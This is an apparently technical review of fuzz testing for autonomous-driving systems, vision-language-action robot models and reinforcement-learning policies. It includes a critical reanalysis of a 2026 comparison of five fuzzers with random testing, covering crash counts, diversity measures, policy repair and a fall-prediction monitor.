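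Like MDPFuzz, BehAVExplor adds a non-failing mutant to the corpus if its behaviour is new or if it comes closer to a failure than its parent did. BehAVExplor uses a different energy rule, which revises a seed's energy after every mutant, raising it after a failure and lowering it slightly each time the fuzzer selects the seed. It makes small mutations to high-energy seeds and gives the other vehicles new routes in low-energy ones.

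Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system, on four driving tasks, with five 12-hour runs per method and task. They sorted the violations into kinds by hand, according to what the car did and why. The averages were:

| Task | Random: violations | Random: kinds | No behaviour guidance: violations | No behaviour guidance: kinds | Full version: violations | Full version: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
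| Cross an intersection | 37.8 | 6.2 | 68.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 | 9.4 |
| Turn left | 34.4 | 4.8 | 87.8 | 4.6 | 78.0 | 8.0 |
| Follow a lane | 15.6 | 4.4 | 58.8 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 5.6 |
| Change lanes | 38.6 | 4.8 | 66.0 | 3.4 | 61.6 | 5.6 |

Removing the behaviour guidance raised the number of violations by 7% to 17% on every task but cut the number of kinds of violation by 29% to 43%. Without the guidance, the fuzzer found many more violations than random testing but slightly fewer kinds. This is the clearest evidence so far that novelty can help, and a count of failures alone would not have shown it. Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication of MDPFuzz relied mainly on such counts, so it could have missed a similar benefit. However, the result depends on the researchers' judgement of which violations are of the same kind.

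The results also depended on how much time each behaviour label covered. On the first task, the fuzzer found five kinds of violation when each label covered a single moment, ten when it covered one second, and eight when it covered 1.5 seconds.

### Vision-language-action models and VLATest

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs movements for a robot arm. One model can attempt many tasks, so the tester has to vary the objects and the wording as well as the starting positions.

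*VLATest*, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call a fuzzer, generates scenes at random and uses no feedback. It picks objects, places them on a table, and can add distracting objects, change the lighting or move the camera. A hand-made list rules out impossible requests, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can. The study ran seven models on 18,604 scenes.

With 1,000 scenes per task, the average success rates were 12.8% for picking up an object, 6.0% for moving one object near another, 1.2% for putting one on top of another and 0.5% for putting one inside another. The best model succeeded in 34.4% of the pick-up scenes. Wang and colleagues also changed the scenes that each model had passed. The models still succeeded in about 61% of these scenes under different lighting, and in 34% when the camera moved by up to five centimetres and turned by up to five degrees. Since the models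 had already passed all of these scenes, the success rate could only fall, and chance may account for part of the drop.

The study reports one coverage measure, the share of the table's area where a target object has appeared. It reached about 64% after 100 scenes and 100% after 1,000, so a fuzzer guided by it would soon stop getting feedback, much as with neuron coverage.

### Guidance from a failure predictor

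*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) added feedback by training a classifier on the scenes already run to predict which new scenes will make the policy fail. Unlike Uesato's classifier, this one needs no records from the policy's training.

One version of the tool gives each candidate scene the score

α*p* + (1 − α)*d*

where *p* is the predicted chance of failure and *d* is the distance to the nearest scene already tested, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α grows with the share of the test budget used, up to 0.85. Suppose that scene X has *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2, while scene Y has *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9. After 50 of 200 tests, α is 0.25, and Y wins by 0.75 to 0.35. After 160 tests, α is 0.8, and X wins by 0.68 to 0.42. Unlike MDPFuzz, this version also generates candidates near scenes that have failed.

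Kanwal and colleagues tested four models on picking up one of seven objects, with 200 tests per run and ten runs per method. The share of tests that failed was:

| Model | Random | Distance only | Best version with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Distance alone added at most 1.5 percentage points. This is compatible with BehAVExplor's result, because FATE-VLA measures how different the scenes are before the robot moves, while BehAVExplor measures what the car did. Two very different table layouts may lead to the same movement.

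The predictor raised the number of failures, but it may have learned something simple, such as which of the seven objects is hardest to grip. For GR00T-N1.6, the failing runs covered 83.0% of the possible positions, compared with 78.2% under random testing, a small gain for nearly twice as many failures. The model's success rate was 34.7% instead of 64.4% because the tool chose harder scenes. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a drop, but the model itself did not change.

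Quality-diversity search has reached these models too, with *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026).

### Instructions as part of the seed

Adding a little noise to an object's position usually leaves the task unchanged, but replacing just one word of an instruction, "near", with "on" creates a new task. An instruction can also be completely reworded and may still describe the same task. A fuzzer that mutates instructions therefore has to check whether the original oracle still applies.

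Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model write ten paraphrases for each task, and two of the researchers checked the paraphrases by hand. With paraphrased instructions, average success at picking up objects fell by about a third. OpenVLA-7b, which contains a large language model, did slightly better with the paraphrases, succeeding 6.4% of the time instead of 5.9%. People can check 40 sentences by hand, but not the thousands that a fuzzer writes.

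CanTest, a tool from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), applies the full fuzzing loop to agents that follow written directions through a simulated environment. Its seeds are instructions, and a feedback score determines how often CanTest selects each one. It makes mild changes to keep the part of an instruction that seems to cause problems, and aggressive changes to send the agent along different routes.

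### Judging whether the robot succeeded

Falls and collisions are easy to detect in a simulator, but judging whether a robot followed a written instruction requires a separate rule for each type of task, such as picking up, moving, stacking or inserting an object. VLATest counts a pick-up as successful if the right object rises at least two centimetres and stays up for five frames.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) points out that such rules check only where objects end up. A robot can knock over a glass, drop the apple, pick it up again and still pass. The paper proposes metamorphic relations and compares the failures they identify with those the usual rules find. Other work relies more on AI models to judge behavior. *VISOR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the oracle, and *MANGO* (2026) uses several AI agents to generate oracles. A failure reported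 this way may be the model's error rather than the robot's.

### How many tests fit in 12 hours

Wang and colleagues give an average of 19.8 seconds per manipulation task, and Kim and colleagues give 150 seconds per driving run. With one simulator running without a break, and a policy that fails on 1% of random tests, a 12-hour campaign gives:

| Tool | Seconds per test | Tests in 12 hours | Expected failures at 1% |
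|---|---|---|---|
| VLATest | 19.8 | about 2,180 | about 22 |
| DriveFuzz | 150 | 288 | about 3 |

A fuzzer running a parser 10,000 times a second would complete 432 million tests in the same 12 hours. The VLATest figure is a little optimistic, because the whole study took about 586 GPU hours for 78,604 runs, or 27 seconds each. At that rate, 12 hours would allow about 1,600 tests and 16 failures. In the driving case, there is a 5.5% chance that random testing finds no failures.

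As with MDPFuzz in CARLA, episodes are slow enough that even elaborate guidance adds little to the total running time. DriveFuzz's own modules take only 6% of it. But slow episodes also mean that the guidance has to work after a few hundred tests instead of millions. FATE-VLA meets this requirement, since it outperformed random testing within the first 50 scenes on three of the four models.

Current VLA models fail far more than 1% of the time, so random testing produces more failures than anyone could reasonably inspect. At OpenVLA-7b's failure rate of about 95%, a 12-hour campaign would produce roughly 2,000 failures. For a model that fails this often, a tool that groups failures by cause would be more useful than one that finds more failures.

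### Failures in the simulator and on the real robot

A simulated crash is evidence about a real vehicle only if the simulator reproduces real driving conditions accurately. In one DriveFuzz run, Autoware issued commands for an increasingly sharp left turn, but CARLA did not apply them properly and the car hit a building. One of CARLA's maps also listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as an open lane. Kim and colleagues did not reproduce the bugs on a real vehicle, leaving that to future work.

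Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulator, LGSVL, which delivered laser-scanner data late, causing wrong decisions. They bypassed Apollo's perception layer and gave the planner the true positions of all objects. This eliminated the false failures but also removed most of the neural networks from the test. BehAVExplor's 16 kinds of violation therefore provide little evidence about the learned part of the system.

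For robot arms, the gap between simulated and real performance could be large. Octo-base, one of the models in VLATest, had a published success rate of 71% on other tasks but completed none of the 1,000 simulated pick-up scenes. Harder scenes may explain part of the difference, and unfamiliar-looking images may explain the rest. If moving a camera by a few centimetres can undo two thirds of a model's successes, differences in texture, light and motor response between a simulator and a real kitchen could plausibly do the same. Simulated tests could also miss failures that occur only on the real robot.

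Replaying a sample of the failures on a real arm would measure the gap between simulation and hardware. Kanwal and colleagues consider large-scale tests of this kind impractical for now because of the cost, the safety risks and the work of resetting the scene after every attempt.

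## The 2026 comparison of five fuzzers with random testing

Until 2026, the developers of policy fuzzers ran most of the tests of them, and several of those tests left out random testing. Kang and colleagues published a broader comparison in July 2026. They ran MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz alongside random testing on the same hardware, with 12 hours for each method on each policy and five repeats. MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three policies, but the version they ran may not have measured coverage. On the two simpler policies, random testing found more crashes than the other four fuzzers did.

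### The three policies

Kang and colleagues chose policies that seldom fail, because a policy that crashes all the time would hide the differences between the fuzzers.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe a start | 2 | 15 | 66 |
| Numbers that the fuzzers change | 1 | 15 | 63 |
| Seeds in the first corpus | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Step limit | 200 | 300 | 200 |
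| Failure rate on 1,000 random starts | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |

In MountainCar, which Trujillo and colleagues used in their work on neuron coverage, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy is a deep Q-network with about 134,000 weights. A run counts as a crash if the car hasn't passed position 0.5, on the right-hand slope, within 200 steps. The starting speed is fixed, so the fuzzers change only the starting position. At the speed of the random tester in this study, 10,000 evenly spaced starts would take about 12 minutes and would show where nearly all the failures are. We therefore can't learn much from MountainCar about the value of guidance.

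The BipedalWalker policy is the same type as the one Pang and colleagues tested. The drivers from earlier CARLA studies were unavailable, so Kang and colleagues used Roach, another driver trained by reinforcement learning. Their CARLA counts therefore cannot be compared with those from the earlier studies. On all three tasks, they counted a crash only if a second, stronger policy succeeded from the same start.

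### Crashes found in 12 hours

The table gives the average number of crashes and the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 ± 155 | 8,026 ± 72 | 157 ± 7 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 ± 105 | 11,945 ± 1,087 | 291 ± 160 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 ± 21 | 1,000 ± 0 | 140 ± 58 |
| G-Model | 1,210 ± 40 | 1,050 ± 48 | 188 ± 18 |
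| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 ± 39 | 97 ± 7 | 77 ± 52 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 ± 87 | 7,330 ± 249 | 195 ± 133 |

MDPFuzz won clearly only on BipedalWalker, where it found 49% more crashes than random testing and 123 times as many as SeqDivFuzz. On MountainCar, it led random testing by 2.3%, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 134 more crashes than random testing, but the standard error of that difference is about 72, so with five runs the difference could easily be due to chance. Its lead over QDFuzz is even less certain. The number of tests that MDPFuzz ran in CARLA varied by 33% between runs, compared with less than 4% for every other method. The paper does not explain this variation, but four runs of 2,200 tests and one that stopped after 750 would produce roughly the same spread.

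Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's advantage over every other method is statistically significant. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. With five pairs per policy, the usual two-sided version of this test can't produce a *p*-value below 0.0625, so no single policy could have reached the 5% level they set. They report one result for all three policies, presumably by pooling the runs. BipedalWalker, where the gaps are large and consistent, may account for most of the pooled result.

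### Speed and guidance

The number of crashes a method finds equals the number of tests it runs times the share that crash. Throughput determines how many tests it runs, and guidance is meant to raise the share that crash.

| Method | MountainCar: tests | Crash rate | BipedalWalker: tests | Crash rate | CARLA: tests | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 0.91% | 444,764 | 1.81% | 2,377 | 6.61% |
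| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 1.31% | 359,301 | 3.32% | 1,909 | 15.19% |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1.21% | 87,379 | 1.14% | 2,217 | 6.33% |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 0.49% | 100,906 | 1.04% | 2,380 | 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1.21% | 7,413 | 1.32% | 2,067 | 3.81% |
| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 1.20% | 131,919 | 5.56% | 2,175 | 9.02% |

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed explains its lead over the slower fuzzers but not over random testing, which ran more tests on every policy. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 19% fewer tests than random testing and crashed the robot 1.8 times as often per test. Its failure rate per test was 1.4 times that of random testing on MountainCar and 2.3 times in CARLA. Guidance therefore helped MDPFuzz, but on MountainCar the lower throughput cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

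QDFuzz had the highest crash rate on BipedalWalker, at 5.56%, but ran only 37% as many tests as MDPFuzz. With as many tests as MDPFuzz, it would probably have found fewer than the 20,000 or so crashes that this rate implies, because it found crashes more slowly as the run went on. The slowdown can be inferred from the area under the study's curve of crashes found against time. For a method that finds crashes at a steady pace, this area is half the final count times 12 hours. Random testing's area on BipedalWalker, 48,439, is almost exactly that. QDFuzz's area, 54,275, is 23% above its steady-pace value, so it found its crashes disproportionately early.

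CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of seeds because they discard them aggressively. Both stopped within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs. This suggests that its program drops a seed after one crash, although that doesn't explain the 1,045 crashes from 10,000 seeds on MountainCar. Either way, the BipedalWalker count probably reflects the rule for discarding seeds more than the novelty measure.

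Stopping early also distorts the area measure. A fuzzer that has found 1,000 crashes by the eighth hour should add at least 4,000 to its area over the remaining four hours, but CureFuzz's total area is only 1,474, so the calculation must have ended when the fuzzer did. The claim that MDPFuzz beats SeqDivFuzz by a factor of more than 600 on this measure is therefore exaggerated, and the true factor is at most about 154.

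*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* ranked CureFuzz and MDPFuzz in the opposite order. It used the original release of MDPFuzz, which spent nearly a second per test computing densities. In the 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz took about 0.12 seconds per test in total. Neither result is much evidence of which tool chooses better tests. CureFuzz had a lower crash rate than random testing on BipedalWalker in 2026, but a fuzzer that discards its productive seeds would have a low rate whatever its novelty measure.

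In CARLA, every method averaged between 18 and 23 seconds per test, so differences in computation mattered much less and the ranking mostly reflects guidance. MDPFuzz had the highest crash rate and SeqDivFuzz the lowest. CARLA would be the best test of guidance if the results varied less between runs.

The study also measured the number of mutations needed per crash. On MountainCar it was about one for MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. This is probably the number of successive mutations between an original seed and the crash. It can't be the number of attempts, because MDPFuzz ran 76 tests per crash on MountainCar. If this interpretation is right, MDPFuzz's crashes there came almost directly from the 10,000 original seeds, and its rules for keeping mutants contributed little to finding them.

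### Did MDPFuzz still measure freshness?

Kang and colleagues say they used the "updated version" of MDPFuzz because of the 2024 replication, in which the coverage-free variant did at least as well as the full tool on most tasks. They don't say whether the updated version computes densities. The replicators' program can fuzz with or without the density models and can also run random testing, according to *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, its page on PyPI, Python's public package index.

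The discussion of the results suggests that MDPFuzz ran with its density models switched off. Kang and colleagues call its guidance "lightweight" and "sensitivity-driven", and contrast it with SeqDivFuzz, which they say loses time computing coverage. That contrast would make little sense if MDPFuzz were computing coverage too.

The number of tests supports the same conclusion. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that computing densities more than doubled the total time on every task except CARLA. With that slowdown, MDPFuzz should have run less than half as many BipedalWalker tests as random testing, which would be fewer than about 222,000, but it ran 359,301. The extra episodes that MDPFuzz needs to estimate sensitivity could account for much of the remaining gap between it and random testing. This evidence is indirect, since faster code or slower simulation would also reduce the density models' share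 of the total time.

So MDPFuzz probably ran without freshness, but the paper does not confirm it. Even if freshness was on, the study did not also run MDPFuzz without it, so we could not credit the win to coverage. The results do support a fuzzer that chooses seeds by sensitivity and keeps mutants that lower the reward.

### What counts as a unique crash

The crash counts above include only "unique" crashes. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if their initial states or state sequences differ. They give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. These would be separate faults, but the rule would also count two crashes if both had the same cause.

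In a simulator whose states are real numbers, almost no two runs are identical, so this rule merges almost no crashes. The BipedalWalker policy failed on 1.6% of the 1,000 random starts used to measure its failure rate, and 1.81% of the random tests produced a "unique" crash. If the rule had removed many duplicates, the unique-crash rate would be well below the failure rate.

In MountainCar, the crash count can greatly overstate the number of separate weaknesses. Only the car's starting position varies between tests. Suppose that the car fails from every position in one short stretch of the valley and nowhere else. A fuzzer that tries 5,000 positions in that stretch reports 5,000 unique crashes, although a developer has one weakness to fix. The study's 5,861 crashes on this task may come from a handful of such stretches.

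The inflation also favours some methods over others. Random tests are independent, while a guided fuzzer that has found a bad region can collect many nearly identical crashing starts from it. MDPFuzz can do this by mutating the parent of a crashing start, and QDFuzz by mutating the crashing start itself. Their higher crash rates may therefore come partly from finding the same faults repeatedly.

The effort needed to find the first failure is a measure that near-copies can't inflate. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, 2026) uses it to compare a new method, PRT, with fuzzing, search-based and generative tools on four benchmarks. PRT ranked among the best on this measure and on test diversity, and needed less than half the effort of random testing. The time this saves depends on the policy. Random testing needs about 63 tests on average to find the first failure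 of a policy that fails 1.6% of the time, which takes about six seconds at the BipedalWalker speed above. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 starts in CARLA, random testing would take about 50 hours, and halving that would save about a day.

### Diversity of inputs and behaviour

Kang and colleagues also measured how varied the crashes were. They compressed the data with PCA, grouped similar crashes into clusters and counted the clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the starts, and output diversity is the number among the state sequences. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. Their threshold was a 20% improvement in this score.

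| Method | BipedalWalker: input | BipedalWalker: output | CARLA: input | CARLA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On MountainCar, every method had an output diversity of 2.0, and input diversity ranged from 2.0 to 2.8.

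No method leads in both the number and the variety of failures found. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, but all of them fell into two behaviour clusters, while random testing's 157 crashes fell into about six. This resembles the BehAVExplor result, in which a fuzzer without behaviour guidance found more violations but fewer kinds. The clustering also fits the large spread in MDPFuzz's CARLA crash counts, because a search that concentrates on a few regions will find many crashes only if it enters a crash-prone one early.

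The input diversity scores are less reliable. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so 2.0 is the lowest possible result, and 20 of the study's 36 diversity scores are exactly 2.0. A score of 2.0 can mean that the crashes are nearly identical or that they are spread too evenly to form separate groups. For example, crashing starts at every position from 1 to 100 form no natural clusters, while starts at 10, 11, 50, 51, 90 and 91 form three, although they cover far less. This would explain why random testing has the lowest possible input diversity in CARLA even though it draws its starts from the whole permitted range. It would also explain why SeqDivFuzz, with 97 crashes on BipedalWalker, scores four times as high as random testing with 8,026, since a few scattered points easily look like separate groups.

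The evidence that SeqDivFuzz finds diverse behaviour is weak. Kang and colleagues say in the text that it has the highest output diversity on BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but their table lists 8.0 as its input diversity and 2.0 as its output diversity. In CARLA, its output diversity averages 8.4, with a standard deviation of more than half that, which is lower than G-Model's average of 10.4.

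Some evidence suggests that the behaviour clusters correspond to real differences. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker falls, two from each of two clusters, using heatmaps that show how much each input contributed to the policy's decisions. In one cluster the robot was moving slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In the other it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. Four falls are too few to validate the whole method, but a developer could use a distinction like this one.

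### The lack of shared starts

Different fuzzers almost never found crashes from the same starts. Kang and colleagues conclude that each tool explores a different region and misses areas that another could cover. They recommend combining a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with a more varied one such as QDFuzz, and suggest training a classifier to assign each seed to the fuzzer that suits it.

The lack of overlap is weak evidence for combining tools, though the advice may still be good. In a space of 15 or 63 real numbers, two runs of random testing would also share almost no starts, even though they search in the same way. A fair test would count the clusters shared by two fuzzers' crashes and compare that number with the count for two runs of the same fuzzer. The monitoring results below suggest that different fuzzers' crashes have a lot in common, because a detector trained on one fuzzer's crashes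 usually detects those of another.

### Repairing the walking robot

Kang and colleagues then used the crashes to retrain the policy, but only for BipedalWalker. They feared overfitting on MountainCar, and retraining on CARLA would have taken more than a month. The learning algorithm had to improve the policy from the recorded rewards, without the correct-action labels that people had given every frame in the earlier ACAS Xu repair.

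The procedure was:

1. Break the recorded episodes into single steps, each with the state, the action and what followed.
2. Put 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary training into a store, and make each crash step ten times as likely to be drawn. About 53% of the draws are then crash steps.
3. Update the network 50,000 times on samples from the store, at a very low learning rate.
4. Fuzz the repaired policy for another 12 hours and count the crashes.

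They also tested each repaired policy with the other methods. In the table below, rows show which method found the crashes used for the repair, and columns show which method tested the repaired policy. The figures are percentage reductions in crashes found, so a negative number means the testing method found more crashes after the repair than before.

| Crashes used for repair | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
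|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8.1 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 | −15.3 | 51.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 10.7 | 19.5 | 0.7 | 9.1 | −23.5 | 59.3 |
| CureFuzz | −47.8 | −26.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | −17.6 | 57.7 |
| G-Model | −27.6 | −15.3 | 2.4 | 14.1 | −17.6 | −2.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 17.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 79.5 |
| QDFuzz | −15.1 | −30.7 | 1.5 | 19.5 | −22.4 | 41.5 |

When each fuzzer tests the policy repaired with its own crashes, QDFuzz shows the largest improvement, with 41.5% fewer crashes. But after that same repair, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes and random testing found 15.1% more. QDFuzz's own crash count also fell further, by more than 50%, after repairs with crashes from four of the other five methods. This shows why a repair shouldn't be tested only with the fuzzer that supplied its training data, as it was in the MDPFuzz and CureFuzz papers.

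Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the crash count for every method. The text gives the reduction as 17.5% to 79.5%, but the table shows 2.0% to 79.5%. Kang and colleagues think these crashes work well because the tool prunes similar ones. That doesn't fit their diversity scores. SeqDivFuzz had the lowest possible output diversity on BipedalWalker, while QDFuzz had the highest, and QDFuzz's crashes made the policy worse against three of the six methods. Another possible reason is how much of each crash the store contained. 10,000 steps drawn evenly from the crashes would include about 118 from each of SeqDivFuzz's 85, enough to train the network on a long stretch of each fall, but only about one from each of MDPFuzz's 8,952.

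The columns for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz carry little information. CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 crashes in every version of the policy, repaired or not, which again looks like a limit built into the tool. SeqDivFuzz found 85 before the repairs and between 75 and 105 afterwards, and most of that variation could be chance. The columns for random testing and MDPFuzz are based on thousands of crashes. In both, repairs using crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz improved the policy, while repairs using crashes from CureFuzz, G-Model and QDFuzz made it worse.

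The crash counts before repair also differ from those in the main experiment, although both came from 12-hour runs on BipedalWalker. QDFuzz found 7,330 crashes in the main experiment and 2,418 in the repair experiment, while random testing found 8,026 and 4,399. The paper doesn't explain these differences. A 41.5% change after the repair is hard to interpret when QDFuzz's count for the unrepaired policy differed threefold between experiments.

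As a simpler check of whether the policy fails less often from ordinary starts, Kang and colleagues reran each repaired policy on the 1,000 random starts, of which the original policy had failed 16. The policy failed on 13 after repair with MDPFuzz's crashes, 19 after repair with QDFuzz's, and 26 after repair with those from random testing. Yet in that last case, a 12-hour random search found 8.1% fewer crashes than before the repair. Both tests use random starts, so their results should have moved in the same direction.

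Most of the failures after repair were regressions, meaning failures from starts that the policy had passed before. The policy failed on 16 starts both before and after the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes, but 14 of the later failures were new, so the repair had apparently cured 14 failures and caused 14 others. The repair with MDPFuzz's crashes apparently cured 12 and caused nine. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the repairs, because BipedalWalker's simulation includes randomness unless the tester holds it fixed. Running the unrepaired policy twice on the same starts would show how many failures change without any repair.

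### Predicting a fall

Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train a monitor that warns of a coming fall. The monitor is TodyNet, a neural network that classifies time series. It receives the observations and actions from 25 consecutive steps and predicts whether the episode will end in a crash. For each fuzzer, the researchers built a set of 3,000 such sequences, 30% of them from crashes, and trained the monitor on part of that set. They then tested the monitor on sequences from the same fuzzer and from the others.

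Most of the accuracies exceeded 95%, including those on another fuzzer's crashes. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 70%. The lowest accuracy, 93.2%, came from the monitor trained on random testing's crashes and tested on CureFuzz's. That monitor raised false alarms on only 0.24% of the normal sequences, so nearly all of its errors were missed crashes. It must have missed about 22% of CureFuzz's crashes.

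The choice of sequences makes the task easier than real monitoring. For a crash, the monitor receives the last 25 steps before the fall, a half second of simulated time in which the robot is probably already tipping over. For a successful run, it receives 25 steps from a random point, usually ordinary walking. High accuracy on this task shows that a falling robot looks different from a walking one, and that robots fall in similar ways whichever fuzzer chose the start. Testing whether the monitor can predict a fall would require sequences that end one or two seconds earlier, to measure how accuracy declines. The study does not report how far in advance the warnings come.

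False alarms would also matter more in use than in the test. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If the windows are independent and each has a 0.24% false-alarm rate, about 2.8% of safe episodes would trigger at least one alarm. In 1,000 episodes of a policy that fails 1.6% of the time, that makes 28 false alarms and at most 16 genuine ones. The highest false-alarm rate in the study was 5.16%, for a monitor trained on CureFuzz's crashes and tested on G-Model's sequences. At that rate, nearly half of safe episodes would trigger an alarm.
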